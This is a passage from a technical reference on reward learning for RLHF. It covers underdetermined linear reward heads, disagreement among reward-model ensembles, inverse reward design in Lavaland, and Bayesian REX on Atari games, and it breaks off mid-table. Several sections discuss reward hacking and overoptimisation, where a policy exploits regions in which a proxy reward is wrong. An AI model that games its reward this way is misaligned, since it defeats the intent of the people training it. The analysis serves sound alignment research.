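Comparisons can also leave a direction undetermined because two features always change together. Suppose that in every training pair the more accurate response is also longer by the same amount, so that every feature difference (accuracy first, then length) is a multiple of (1, 1). When both features differ by 1, the margin is the sum of the two weights. If raters choose the more accurate response 88% of the time in such pairs, the sum must be 2. More pairs of this kind measure the sum more precisely but provide no information about how it divides between accuracy and length.

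Best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning may then produce responses in which the two features no longer vary together. The table shows the scores of three such responses under three sets of weights that fit the training data equally well.

| Weights (accuracy, length) | Concise and correct (4, 1) | Long and mostly correct (3, 3) | Very long and wrong (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 8 | 6 | 0 |
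| (1, 1) | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 6 | 10 |

Each set of weights picks a different winner. The long, mostly correct response scores 6 every time because its features lie along (1, 1), the only direction the data cover. A small penalty on ‖w‖² leads to the weights (1, 1), the shortest vector whose entries sum to 2. With these weights, the head scores the concise correct answer and the very long wrong one equally, so it predicts a preference of 50%, the same prediction it would make if raters had seen many such pairs and split evenly.

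The posterior is more informative. If the prior variance of each weight is 1, the accuracy weight minus the length weight has a variance of 2, and training on any number of these pairs doesn't change it. For a new pair with difference (1, −1), in which one response is more accurate and the other is longer, the margin has a posterior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.4, which shows that the 50% reflects ignorance.

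Even a few comparisons in which the longer response is less accurate would help. If a rater chooses the more accurate response in one such pair, with difference (1, −1), the probability that accuracy has the larger weight rises from 50% to 73%. Fifty such pairs would reduce the standard deviation to between 0.3 and 0.4, depending on how evenly raters split. But to collect them, someone has to notice that length and accuracy have moved together, which is easy with two named features and much harder with the 4,096 unlabelled components of a hidden state.

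### Ten reward heads trained on the same data

If the data leave some directions uncovered, reward models trained on the same comparisons should give different rewards. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan measured these differences in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025). They trained Gemma-2B-IT, a small open model from Google, as a reward model on about 50,000 preference pairs. They then froze the network, attached nine more heads with 2,048 weights each, and trained all ten heads on the same data for half a pass. The resulting ten reward models share every feature and can differ only in w, so the experiment leaves out any uncertainty about the features, although the paper describes the models as independently trained.

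They tested the heads on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. For each pair, they calculated how much the preferred response's score and the margin between the two responses' scores each varied across the ten heads, measured as variance. The figures below come from their paper on risk-aware alignment, which puts the scores on a scale from 1 to 20.

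| RewardBench category | Variance of score (mean) | Variance of margin (mean) | Variance of margin (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

If the heads differed only by constant offsets, they would agree on every margin, and the variance of the margin across heads would be zero. The variance is above zero in every category, so offsets can't fully explain the heads' disagreement.

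But they do seem to explain most of the spread in raw scores. If each head's deviations on the two responses were independent and equally large, the margin's variance would be twice that of a single score, or between 8 and 11. The actual mean variances are between 0.09 and 2.37. The 2025 paper calls the variance of the margins substantial, which is fair for Chat, where a typical standard deviation is over 1, but not for Reasoning.

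The offsets probably come from features that nearly all responses share, since the heads have no constant term. The starting weights may also contribute substantially. Banerjee and colleagues used a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and declined over 2,060 steps, so no weight could have moved by much more than 0.01. If the nine new heads used the same initialisation as Huang and colleagues, their starting weights had a standard deviation of about 0.022. Much of the initial randomness would then have remained after training, and a different initial scale would have produced a different amount of disagreement. The spread of the ten heads is therefore not a reliable estimate of the width of the posterior.

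Variation in the margin also doesn't show that the heads rank the responses differently. If the heads' weight vectors were different positive multiples of one vector, the heads would rank every pair the same way, but their margins would vary. With an average margin of 5, a 20% standard deviation in the scale of the heads is enough to give a variance of 1. Heads may also disagree when the variance is low. If the two responses in a reasoning pair are nearly identical apart from one wrong step, all the margins may be tiny, and the heads could still differ on which response ranks higher. Counting the pairs that heads rank in opposite orders would be a more direct test of disagreement.

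### When all the consistent rewards agree

Ambiguity about the reward function is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues build their analysis around this idea, and show that noisy comparisons meet the condition when the data are unlimited and the learner uses the reward in the environment where it was learned.

With a finite dataset and a linear head, one can check whether the comparisons determine the ranking of any two responses, A and B. Suppose at least one weight vector w ranks all the training pairs correctly. Then every such w ranks A above B exactly when A's features minus B's are a sum of positive multiples of one or more training differences, where a training difference is the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's. Adding up the margins shows that this is sufficient, and Farkas' lemma, a standard result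 in linear algebra, shows that it is also necessary.

In the two-feature example of the previous section, the new pair had a difference of (1, −2), which equals 0.5 × (1, −1) minus 0.5 × (−1, 3). Weights that fit the data disagree about this pair because the second multiple is negative. In the length and accuracy example, the data settle only pairs whose difference lies along (1, 1). The condition is therefore quite demanding, and when there are many features, pairs unlike those that raters judged can easily fail it.

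The learned reward also has to hold for responses the policy might produce after training, which may be unlike any in the dataset. Skalse and colleagues note that when the states an agent can reach in use are very different from those in training, there are no guarantees, and the learned reward depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias (its built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others). Optimisation makes this worse because it favours responses with unusually high scores, and some of these score highly only because of weights that the data never constrained.

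Agreement about the best response may not be enough either. Skalse and colleagues observe that practitioners often use reinforcement learning algorithms that aren't guaranteed to find the optimal policy, so it may be wise to preserve the ranking of all policies, not just the top one. Suppose one reward function gives responses A, B and C scores of 10, 5 and 0, and another gives them 10, 0 and 5. Both give A the highest score. But if the reference model writes A only once in a million attempts, best-of-n sampling with a thousand candidates has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. If the candidates include B and C but not A, it returns B under the first reward function and C under the second.

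## Inverse reward design: treating a written reward as evidence

A trained reward head has a value for every weight, including those that no comparison constrains. Hand-written reward functions have the same problem. If an engineer writes a reward function for a delivery robot and tests it on lawns and dirt paths, the function also assigns a reward to lava, which the engineer never considered. Inverse reward design (IRD) gives the robot a way to discount such accidental values.

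### The designer's choice as data

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues assume that designers tend to choose proxy rewards that lead to truly good behaviour in training. The proxy's values need not resemble those of the true reward. They compare interpreting a proxy to ordinary conversation, where someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. What can be inferred from a proxy likewise depends on what else the designer could have written.

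Let φ(ξ) be the features of a trajectory ξ, so that its true reward is w·φ(ξ). Let μ(w̃) be the average features of the trajectories that the robot produces in the training environment when it optimises the proxy weights w̃. The true value of that behaviour is w·μ(w̃), and the team's model of the designer is

P(w̃ | w) = exp(α w·μ(w̃)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = ∫ exp(α w·μ(v)) dv.

The integral runs over every proxy v that the designer might have written. The number α describes how good designers are at choosing proxies. At α = 0 they choose at random, and as α grows they almost always choose one of the best. (The paper's symbol for it is β, which here already stands for the strength of the KL penalty.) Multiplying by a prior gives the posterior:

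P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(α w·μ(w̃)) / Z(w).

Suppose the training environment offers two routes. The short one takes 4 steps, 2 of them on grass, and the long one takes 6 steps on dirt. The engineer's proxy gives −1 per step, −3 per grass cell and 0 for lava, so the robot takes the long route. Suppose also that half of all possible proxies lead the robot to take the short route and half the long one, that α is 1, and that the four candidate true rewards below start out equally likely.

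| Candidate | Weights (step, grass, lava) | Short route | Long route | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lava is neutral | (−1, −3, 0) | −10 | −6 | 0.98 | 0.305 |
| B: lava is harmful | (−1, −3, −10) | −10 | −6 | 0.98 | 0.305 |
| C: lava is valuable | (−1, −3, 10) | −10 | −6 | 0.98 | 0.305 |
| D: grass hardly matters | (−1, −0.5, 0) | −5 | −6 | 0.27 | 0.084 |

The long route is good evidence against D but no evidence about lava. The engineer's lava weight doesn't matter either, because the posterior depends on the proxy only through μ(w̃). If she had written −50 for lava, the robot would have taken the same route and the posterior would be the same. Ignoring the weight loses information if she chose it deliberately, but is right if it was an accident.

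### Two approximations to the constant

Dividing by Z(w) stops a reward function from gaining support merely by scoring everything highly. For example, if the designer cared about nothing, w would be 0 and the numerator exp(α w·μ(w̃)) would be 1, about 400 times its value for A. After the division, the likelihood is 0.5 for w = 0 and 0.98 for A.

Most posteriors involve one constant that nobody can compute, the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. It usually causes no trouble, because it is the same for every w and cancels when a sampling algorithm compares two values of w. Z(w) differs from one w to the next, so it doesn't cancel. Statisticians call such a problem doubly intractable. Here even a single term of the integral is expensive, since finding μ(v) means solving a planning problem to see what the robot would do under proxy v, and there are infinitely many proxies. (Comparisons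 avoid all this, because the Bradley-Terry likelihood needs only the features of the two options, a fact that Bayesian REX exploits to sample reward weights from ranked demonstrations.)

The team tried two ways around the problem. One is to draw a finite set of proxies at random, solve the planning problem for each, and replace the integral with a sum. The resulting behaviours don't depend on w, so the robot can reuse them for every candidate. Adding the behaviour that is optimal for the candidate w itself helped, though it requires solving one more planning problem per candidate. It probably helps because a random set may contain no proxy whose behaviour does well under w, which would make the sum too small and the likelihood of w too high.

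The other approximation replaces the integral over proxies with one over trajectories:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × [exp(w·μ(w̃)) / ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ]^α.

Maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method for learning from demonstrations, assumes that people produce each trajectory with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The expression in square brackets is the likelihood that this method assigns to one demonstration with features μ(w̃). The robot updates as if it had observed α demonstrations of the behaviour the proxy produces, with a larger α representing more trust in the designer.

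The two constants compare the proxy's behaviour with different alternatives. The original Z(w) includes only behaviour that some proxy would produce, while the trajectory version includes everything the robot could physically do, such as wandering in circles. In the two-route example, the constants agree when α is 1. When α is 5, the likelihood of D is 0.0067 with the original constant and 0.0014 with the trajectory version.

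### Lavaland

The team tested IRD in Lavaland, a gridworld where a robot has to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

In the two simpler versions, the robot's features identify the terrain directly, and the team picked the proxies at random. One version has a lava feature that is always zero in training, so every weight on it leads to the same training behaviour. The other version models reward hacking with two sensors that agree throughout training. At test time, one sensor reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target, so a proxy that relies on the wrong sensor sends the robot into the lava.

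In the harder versions, each cell produces 50 numbers instead of a terrain label. The numbers are drawn from a Gaussian distribution that depends on the cell's terrain. The designer wants to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and has forgotten that lava exists. The team built this proxy reward in two ways. For the "raw observations" condition, they sampled 1,000 examples of the three known terrains and fitted a linear regression from the 50 numbers to the reward. For the "classifier features" condition, they trained a classifier to recognise the three terrains and attached the rewards to its outputs.

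The team measured the fraction of runs in which the robot entered at least one lava cell, but reported the results only in a bar chart, without exact figures. Robots that combined IRD with cautious planning avoided lava much better than robots that took the proxy literally, and IRD reduced both side effects and reward hacking. The results with raw observations were close to those in the simple versions, although the robot had no lava feature and the designer had never thought of lava. With classifier features, all the methods did much worse. The classifier has to label each lava cell as one of the classes it was trained on, so it has a fair chance of labeling at least one of them as a target. The inference is also harder, because the proxy is no longer a linear function of the 50 numbers.

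These results are evidence that the inference correctly identifies what the written reward left out. They are weaker evidence that it makes robots useful, since a robot that never moved would also avoid the lava. The designers were also simulated, so the experiment could not test whether real people choose proxy rewards the way the model assumes.

### Acting on the posterior

A robot with a posterior over rewards still needs a rule for choosing what to do. The obvious rule, maximising expected reward, ignores the robot's uncertainty. The reward is linear in w, so the expected reward of a trajectory ξ is w̄·φ(ξ), where w̄ is the posterior mean. A narrow posterior and a very wide one therefore lead to identical behaviour if their means are the same.

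Suppose the robot from the two-route example is given a new map with a 2-step route that includes one step on lava and a 6-step route entirely on dirt. The dirt route is worth −6 under every candidate. The lava route is worth −2 under A and D, −12 under B and 8 under C. B and C are equally likely, so the mean lava weight is zero and the lava route is worth −2 on average. If the robot maximizes average reward, it takes the lava route, as it would have under the original proxy.

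The robot's choice depends heavily on the prior. If C had no prior probability, the lava route would be worth −6.4 on average and the robot would take the dirt route. A prior under which unfamiliar things are more likely to be harmful than valuable can produce caution without a special planning rule.

Hadfield-Menell's team instead drew a set of weight vectors w from the posterior and picked the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward over that set. In the example, the lowest values are −12 for lava and −6 for dirt, so the robot takes the dirt route. The team compared applying a single worst-case w to the whole trajectory with picking the worst w separately at every step. The step-by-step version is more pessimistic, but it was also much more reliable. The team suggests this is because it can use one sampled w that penalises lava and another that penalises some other terrain, whereas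 the whole-trajectory version needs a single sample that captures the worst case for every terrain at once.

Worst-case planning has the same baseline problem as taking the lowest score from several reward models, because the result depends on where zero is set. If we subtract the value of the lava route from both routes under each candidate, the lava route is worth 0 under all of them, and the dirt route is worth −4, 6, −14 and −4. The lowest values are then 0 for lava and −14 for dirt, so the robot chooses lava. If we subtract the value of the dirt route instead, the lowest values are 0 for dirt and −6 for lava, so the robot chooses dirt. In general, when one of two options is the reference point, the robot picks it unless the other option is worth more under every sampled w.

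The team tried three reference points. One fixed the value of the starting state at zero, so a robot with very uncertain rewards would tend to stay put. Another used the average features from training, so the robot would fall back on familiar behaviour. The third subtracted the logarithm of the maximum-entropy constant, which roughly adjusts for how much reward is available in the environment. The training average worked best in a preliminary comparison. The team attributes this to the similarity between the test and training maps, and expects the right choice to vary with the situation.

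Even with a good reference point, worst-case planning can't distinguish unfamiliar harm from unfamiliar benefit. If C is the true reward, the lava route is worth 8, and the robot gives up 14 points by taking the dirt route. The paper illustrates the same problem with a giant pot of gold and suggests asking the designer more questions, as active IRD later did.

### A separate proxy for each environment

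IRD was designed to make a robot more careful with a reward that someone has already written. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used the same inference to make rewards easier to write. Tuning one reward for many environments is frustrating, since a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one often breaks it in another. Their method lets the designer write a different proxy for each environment and then infers a common true reward. If the proxies are independent given the true reward, the likelihoods multiply:

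P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) × Π P(w̃_i | w, M_i),

where M_i is the environment for which the designer wrote w̃_i. In the lava example, suppose the engineer sees the new map and writes a second proxy, under which the robot takes the dirt route. If half of the possible proxies again lead to each route, the posterior probability of B rises from 0.305 to 0.98. The two proxies may have completely different weights, as only the behaviour counts.

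Ratner and colleagues approximated the constant with randomly sampled proxies, drew weights from the posterior with the Metropolis algorithm, and had the robot plan using the posterior mean. They then ran the human studies that the Lavaland experiment lacked. Thirty participants adjusted sliders to design rewards for five gridworlds, and another 60 did so for a simulated robot arm that had to keep away from a person, a vase and a table. Participants wrote both separate proxies and a joint reward. Across the two studies, writing separate proxies took 51.4% less time, and participants rated it 84.6% easier. It also led to 69.8% less regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible plan, on environments the designers hadn't seen.

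Some of the improvement could have come from the inference rather than from splitting up the task, so the researchers also applied IRD to the jointly designed rewards. This reduced regret, but separate proxies still did significantly better.

In further experiments, the method helped most when each gridworld contained three or four of the five terrain types. With two, the trade-offs were easy under either method, and with all five, the designer had to weigh every terrain type at once under either method. Environments in which few reward functions produced the desired route generally took people longer but led to lower regret. This matches the geometry of comparisons, where a smaller set of consistent reward functions leaves less room for error.

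The participants had an easier job than real designers because the researchers showed them the route they were supposed to produce. The independence assumption is also questionable. A designer who underestimates how fragile vases are will probably do so in every environment, and multiplying the likelihoods then makes the posterior too confident in that mistake.

### How much an inferred reward can improve on the proxy

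Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, studied an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy that maximises a proxy r̂. They model the true reward r* as random and consider replacing the proxy with

r̂′ = E[r* | r̂],

the expected true reward of each outcome given the proxy. This is the posterior-mean reward of IRD, with the prior and the model of the designer left general. They prove that an agent that optimises r̂′ gets at least as much true reward, on average, as one that optimises r̂. Given the proxy, r̂′ is the best available estimate of the value of every outcome, so no policy based only on the proxy and the environment can do better on average.

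If the prior and the model of the designer are right, worst-case planning too can only lower the average true reward. The argument for it has to be that the prior or the model may be wrong, or that disasters deserve more weight than an average gives them.

But r̂′ comes from r̂, so it contains no more information about r* than r̂ does. Marklund and colleagues' main theorem shows that this information must be at least D/p to keep the average true reward above a safety threshold V. Here p is the chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, using the outcome for which that average is highest. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability ε, where ε is roughly the true reward from optimising an arbitrary, unrelated objective.

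If, for illustration, V = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and p is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the proxy must carry about 4 million bits. A comparison carries at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million comparisons. The largest dataset in *RewardUQ* has about 273,000. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger for a coding agent that manages a company's software.

The same minimum applies to a worst-case reward computed in advance, because that reward is also a function of the proxy. The theorem does not cover a reference point computed in the new environment, such as the robot's starting state, because it assumes that the proxy depends on the environment only through r*. This may be an advantage of worst-case planning, since an agent that does nothing clever is safe in the paper's model.

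Like the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Marklund and colleagues relax this by allowing known groups of outcomes to share a reward, but they still allow no generalisation between groups. A linear reward head is at the other extreme, because a few thousand weights determine the reward of every response. The bound wouldn't apply if human preferences were linear in the hidden state, but nobody has shown that they are.

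Their other main result is more encouraging. A proxy with very little information can still improve on a safe baseline if a KL penalty keeps the agent close enough to that baseline. The proof only shows that some such proxy exists, not that any particular reward model is one, but it supports limiting how hard one optimises.

### Translating IRD to language models

Each part of IRD has a counterpart in RLHF.

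| Inverse reward design | Language model |
|---|---|
| Proxy weights w̃ | The trained reward head |
| Training environment | The training prompts and the responses within reach of the reference model |
| Trajectory features φ(ξ) | The final hidden state h(x, y) |
| Planning | Policy optimisation, for example with PPO |
| μ(w̃) | The average final hidden state of the optimised policy's responses |

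Researchers already use some of this vocabulary. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) calls the trained reward model the proxy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how a policy can exploit regions where the reward model is inaccurate, much like a robot leaving the terrain where its designer tested it.

No published work appears to have applied IRD to a language model. The closest methods use IRL. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward that explains how a tuned model's responses differ from those of its base model, *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) extracts rewards from models trained with RLHF, and *The Alignment Auditor* infers a distribution over the objectives of a detoxified model. These methods infer the proxy reward that produced a model's behaviour, whereas IRD takes the proxy as given and infers what people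 wanted.

IRD's assumption about the designer is the part that fits reward modelling least well. IRD assumes that designers favour a proxy because of the behaviour it leads to, whereas training selects a reward head because it predicts raters' choices, before anyone has optimised a model against it. The assumption becomes more plausible if developers tune a model against the head, read the responses and fix the data when they dislike them. The head they keep is then evidence that its optimised behaviour was acceptable on those prompts.

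When the comparisons are available, the Bradley-Terry likelihood uses them directly and needs no planning. IRD seems more useful when they aren't, for example when a company has released a reward model but not its data. It also suits rewards that someone wrote by hand, such as a coding reward that adds points for passing tests and subtracts them for long programs.

Overoptimisation causes a deeper problem because a reward head can fail even on its training prompts, whereas Lavaland's proxies failed only on new maps. If optimising the head leads to long, wrong answers on the training prompts, IRD would count those answers as evidence that people want them. To avoid this, one would have to compute μ(w̃) from a policy optimised only as far as developers had checked and approved.

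Worst-case planning would score each response by its lowest reward across many plausible heads. A reference subtracted for each prompt, such as the average hidden state of the reference model's responses, would take the place of the robot's starting state. The drawback would also remain, since an excellent but unfamiliar kind of answer would score badly under at least some of the heads.

The separate proxies could be separate heads on the same frozen network, for example one each for coding, medical questions and casual chat. Each head would count as evidence only about its own prompts. This approach assumes that all the heads share one true reward, which is false for data like Cheng and colleagues', where academic and business readers want different answers to the same question.

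### Reweighting responses in place of retraining

The obstacle is the compute needed to estimate Z(w). Sampling 1,000 proxies in a gridworld means solving 1,000 small planning problems, but for a language model it would mean tuning the model 1,000 times. The exact solution to the RLHF objective suggests a method that needs less compute. The derivation below is original to this reference and untested.

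For any head weights v, the optimal policy gives response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(v·h(x, y)/β). Its average hidden state on prompt x is therefore

μ(v, x) = E[h exp(v·h/β)] / E[exp(v·h/β)],

where both expectations are over responses from the reference model. So we can draw n responses to each prompt once, store their hidden states h₁, …, h_n, and estimate

μ(v, x) ≈ Σ a_i h_i, where a_i = exp(v·h_i/β) / Σ_j exp(v·h_j/β).

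Averaging over prompts gives an estimate of μ(v). A different head changes the weights a_i but requires no new text or training, so trying thousands of heads takes only matrix multiplication. Z(w) is then approximately proportional to the average of exp(α w·μ(v)) over the sampled heads. Hadfield-Menell's team found it helpful to add a term for the behaviour that is optimal for w itself, which takes almost no extra computation.

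*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the same weights for training, showing that fine-tuning on responses weighted by their exponentiated reward fits a model to this optimal policy. According to the paper, very sharp rewards leave the optimal policy with little overlap with the reference model, which causes problems for reweighting.

If the KL divergence of the optimal policy π_v from the reference model is KL nats (the unit for natural logarithms), a typical response from π_v is about exp(KL) times as probable under π_v as under the reference model. The stored sample must therefore contain roughly exp(KL) responses per prompt to be likely to include one typical of π_v. That is about 7 responses at 2 nats, 150 at 5 nats, 22,000 at 10 nats and 485 million at 20 nats.

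Even these figures may be optimistic. If the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a bell curve, the average reward under π_v at 10 nats is about 4.5 standard deviations above the reference model's average. Only one reference response in 260,000 scores that high.

With 1,000 prompts, 22,000 responses to each and 500 tokens per response, the reference model would have to generate 11 billion tokens. Storing 4,096 numbers per response at two bytes each would take about 180 gigabytes. This is expensive but possible, and only has to be done once, though it would be infeasible at 20 nats.

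If the sample is too small, nearly all the weight falls on the response with the highest reward, and the estimate becomes the result of best-of-n sampling. It then describes a policy optimised more weakly than intended and omits the rare responses where a proxy is most likely to fail. 1/Σa_i², often called the effective sample size, can help detect this problem because it falls towards 1 as the weight concentrates. A high value doesn't rule out a poor estimate, since the sample may be missing a rare response with an enormous reward.

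Drawing responses from a model already tuned on w̃ would help with heads similar to w̃. If the tuned model is close to its optimum, the weights become proportional to exp((v − w̃)·h/β), and the number of responses needed depends on the divergence between the policies optimised for v and w̃, which may be much smaller. Heads that differ a lot from w̃ would still require too many responses.

The method is most practical when developers use best-of-n sampling with a small n. If they pick the best of 16 responses, "planning" for a head means scoring 16 stored responses to each prompt and keeping the highest-scoring one. This requires no exponential weights, and the only approximation left is the sampling error from using a limited number of prompts and responses.

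## Sampling reward weights from ranked demonstrations

Planning also takes the most computation in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a posterior over rewards from demonstrations. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) avoids this computation by learning from rankings of the demonstrations. Its algorithm, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), samples the last-layer weights of an otherwise frozen network, which is almost the same as inferring the weights of a reward head.

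### The likelihood of a demonstrated action

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), treat each action an expert takes as evidence about the expert's reward function R. Let Q*(s, a) be the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The expert is more likely to choose actions with a higher Q*:

P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(α Q*(s, b)).

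The sum runs over all actions available in s. As in IRD, α measures how reliably the expert chooses well. With two actions and α = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model with Q* in place of the reward. The likelihood of a whole demonstration is the product of these probabilities over its steps.

Suppose a driver turns left at a junction. Right leads home, and left leads to a second junction where the driver can go to a café or a petrol station. If coffee is worth 3, petrol 1 and home 2, the best result after turning left is worth 3, and the probability of turning left is 73%. If coffee is worth 0, the best result after turning left is petrol, worth 1, and the probability falls to 27%. Calculating either probability requires knowing what an optimal driver would do at the second junction. When a task has thousands of steps, this means solving a large planning problem for every candidate reward.

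### A random walk over reward functions

The posterior has no simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The simplest form of MCMC, the Metropolis algorithm, starts at a random reward function and proposes a small random change. It always accepts a change that raises the posterior probability. It accepts a change that lowers the posterior probability with a probability equal to the new posterior divided by the old one, and otherwise keeps the current reward function. It records the current reward function after every step.

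In the two-feature example of the reward head, the likelihood was 0.53 for w = (2, 1) and 0.17 for w = (1, 0). With a flat prior, the algorithm always accepts a move from (1, 0) to (2, 1) and accepts the reverse move about a third of the time. Moves in the two directions balance when the algorithm spends about three times as long at (2, 1) as at (1, 0), which matches the ratio of their posterior probabilities.

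The posterior's normalizing constant cancels from this ratio. Ramachandran and Amir also treat the sum over actions in the likelihood as a constant, but it changes with the reward, like Z(w) in IRD, so it doesn't cancel. Later papers keep the sum, as in the formula above.

Each proposal still requires Q*. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, reduces the computation by storing the optimal policy for the current reward. A small change in the reward often leaves this policy optimal, and when it doesn't, a few steps of planning from the old policy usually find the new one.

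The time PolicyWalk needs rises steeply with the size of the environment. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) reports timings on small gridworlds. The time per effective sample, a measure that accounts for the similarity between successive samples, was 0.86 seconds with 9 states, 9 seconds with 36 and 246 seconds with 144.

ValueWalk proposes values of Q* and computes the reward from them as R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[max_b Q*(s′, b)]. This needs no planning, and it took 0.77 seconds per effective sample with 144 states. But it took 2 to 19 hours on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

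### Bayesian REX step by step

Brown and colleagues tested Bayesian REX on five Atari games. For each game, they ranked 12 recordings of partly trained agents by final score. Each pair of recordings gives one preference label, for a total of 66. The team hid the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the network couldn't read them.

The algorithm first learns features. A convolutional network turns four successive frames of the game into 64 numbers, φ(s). The team trained it to predict the rankings and also to do four tasks that need no labels:

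- predict the action taken between two frames
- predict the next features from the current ones and the action
- estimate how far apart in time two frames are
- reconstruct the frames from the features

They then froze the network. The reward for a frame is w·φ(s), so the total reward for a recording is w·Φ, where Φ is the sum of φ(s) over all its frames. The algorithm computes and stores Φ once for each recording. The dataset is then 12 vectors of 64 numbers and their ranking.

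The sampler starts with a random w of length 1. At each step it adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight and rescales the result to length 1. It then computes the preference likelihood,

Π σ(w·Φ_better − w·Φ_worse),

and accepts or rejects the new w by the Metropolis rule. The team ran 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every twentieth sample after that, which leaves 9,750.

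A typical proposal turns w by about 2.3 degrees, though the team used steps ten times as large for Seaquest. The step size has to be a compromise because, as Bajgar and colleagues explain, large steps lead to many rejections and small ones to highly correlated samples.

Fixing the length of w also fixes how predictable the rankings are, so Bayesian REX assumes this predictability rather than inferring it. The prior rules out any w that gives the lowest-ranked recording a negative total reward. Even in that recording, the average reward per frame must therefore be at least zero, which favours functions that reward an agent for staying alive.

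### Where the savings come from

Suppose there are m recordings of T frames each, N proposals and k features, and that one pass through the network takes |R| operations. If each proposal could change any weight in the network, the sampler would have to run every frame through the network again for every proposal, which would take O(mTN|R|) operations.

With frozen features, the network processes each frame only once, which takes mT|R| operations. Each proposal then takes m dot products of k multiplications each, so N proposals take mkN. The total is O(mT|R| + mkN), where the |R| term no longer grows with N.

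For example, changing the whole network for each of 100,000 proposals would take 6 quadrillion multiplications if there were 12 recordings of 1,000 frames each and the network used 5 million multiplications per frame. With frozen features, the single pass through the network takes 60 billion multiplications, and all the sampling after it takes 77 million.

Brown and colleagues used Bayesian REX to generate 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, without using its graphics processor. They estimate that one sample from standard Bayesian IRL would take over 10 hours of reinforcement learning on a GPU, so 100,000 would take more than a century. This comparison slightly favors Bayesian REX because it assumes that each new reward requires training an agent from scratch. They considered reusing earlier training but noted that it isn't guaranteed to help.

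Giving up planning also loses some information. In gridworlds small enough to run both methods, Bayesian IRL received optimal demonstrations and Bayesian REX received ranked recordings of random behaviour. With two demonstrations each, the policy from Bayesian REX earned 1.78 less true reward than the best possible policy, while the one from Bayesian IRL earned only 0.04 less. With ten each, they were about equal. Two ranked recordings give a single comparison, whereas an optimal action is evidence that the action is better than every alternative in that state. When only the ranked recordings were available, Bayesian REX did far better, because Bayesian IRL treated poor behaviour as though the demonstrator had intended it.

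### Results on five Atari games

The team tested the inferred rewards by training new agents on them with PPO. They tried both the posterior mean of w and the most probable w in the sample. The comparison method, T-REX, trains a single reward network on the same rankings.

| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, mean w | Bayesian REX, most probable w | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
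| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

(The paper's appendix swaps the two Bayesian REX columns, but a separate evaluation of the Enduro agents agrees with the order here.)

Every agent beat the best demonstration. Bayesian REX did clearly better than T-REX on Beam Rider and Breakout and clearly worse on Enduro. It also did worse on Seaquest, and on Space Invaders it did better only with the mean w. With the mean w, the differences on Seaquest and Space Invaders are small compared with the variation between games.

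Ramachandran and Amir proved that optimising the posterior-mean reward minimises the expected loss, which would favour the mean w. The experiments don't show whether the mean is better in practice. It did better on three games here, but in an earlier version of the work, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), the most probable w did better on four.

No choice of w can reward something that the features fail to represent, and the features had a large effect on scores. Brown and Niekum trained their features on the rankings alone, and their Beam Rider agents scored only 879 and 1,843. They suspected that the features had overfitted the rankings. The later paper also tried features trained only on the four label-free tasks. Agents using these features scored under 200 on Beam Rider and 0 on Enduro, but did well on Breakout and Seaquest.

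### A policy that does nothing

The posterior can also be used to evaluate a policy without training anything new. Each policy played 100 games, and its feature sums were averaged over those games. The dot product of this average with each sampled w gives a distribution of predicted returns. The reported statistics were the distribution's mean and its 5th percentile, which 95% of the predicted returns exceed.

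The Beam Rider evaluation covered four agents, A to D, taken from successive stages of training on the real score, and a "no-op" policy that never presses a button.

| Policy | Predicted mean | 5th percentile | Real score | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1,373 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 | 1,413 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 | 2,390 |
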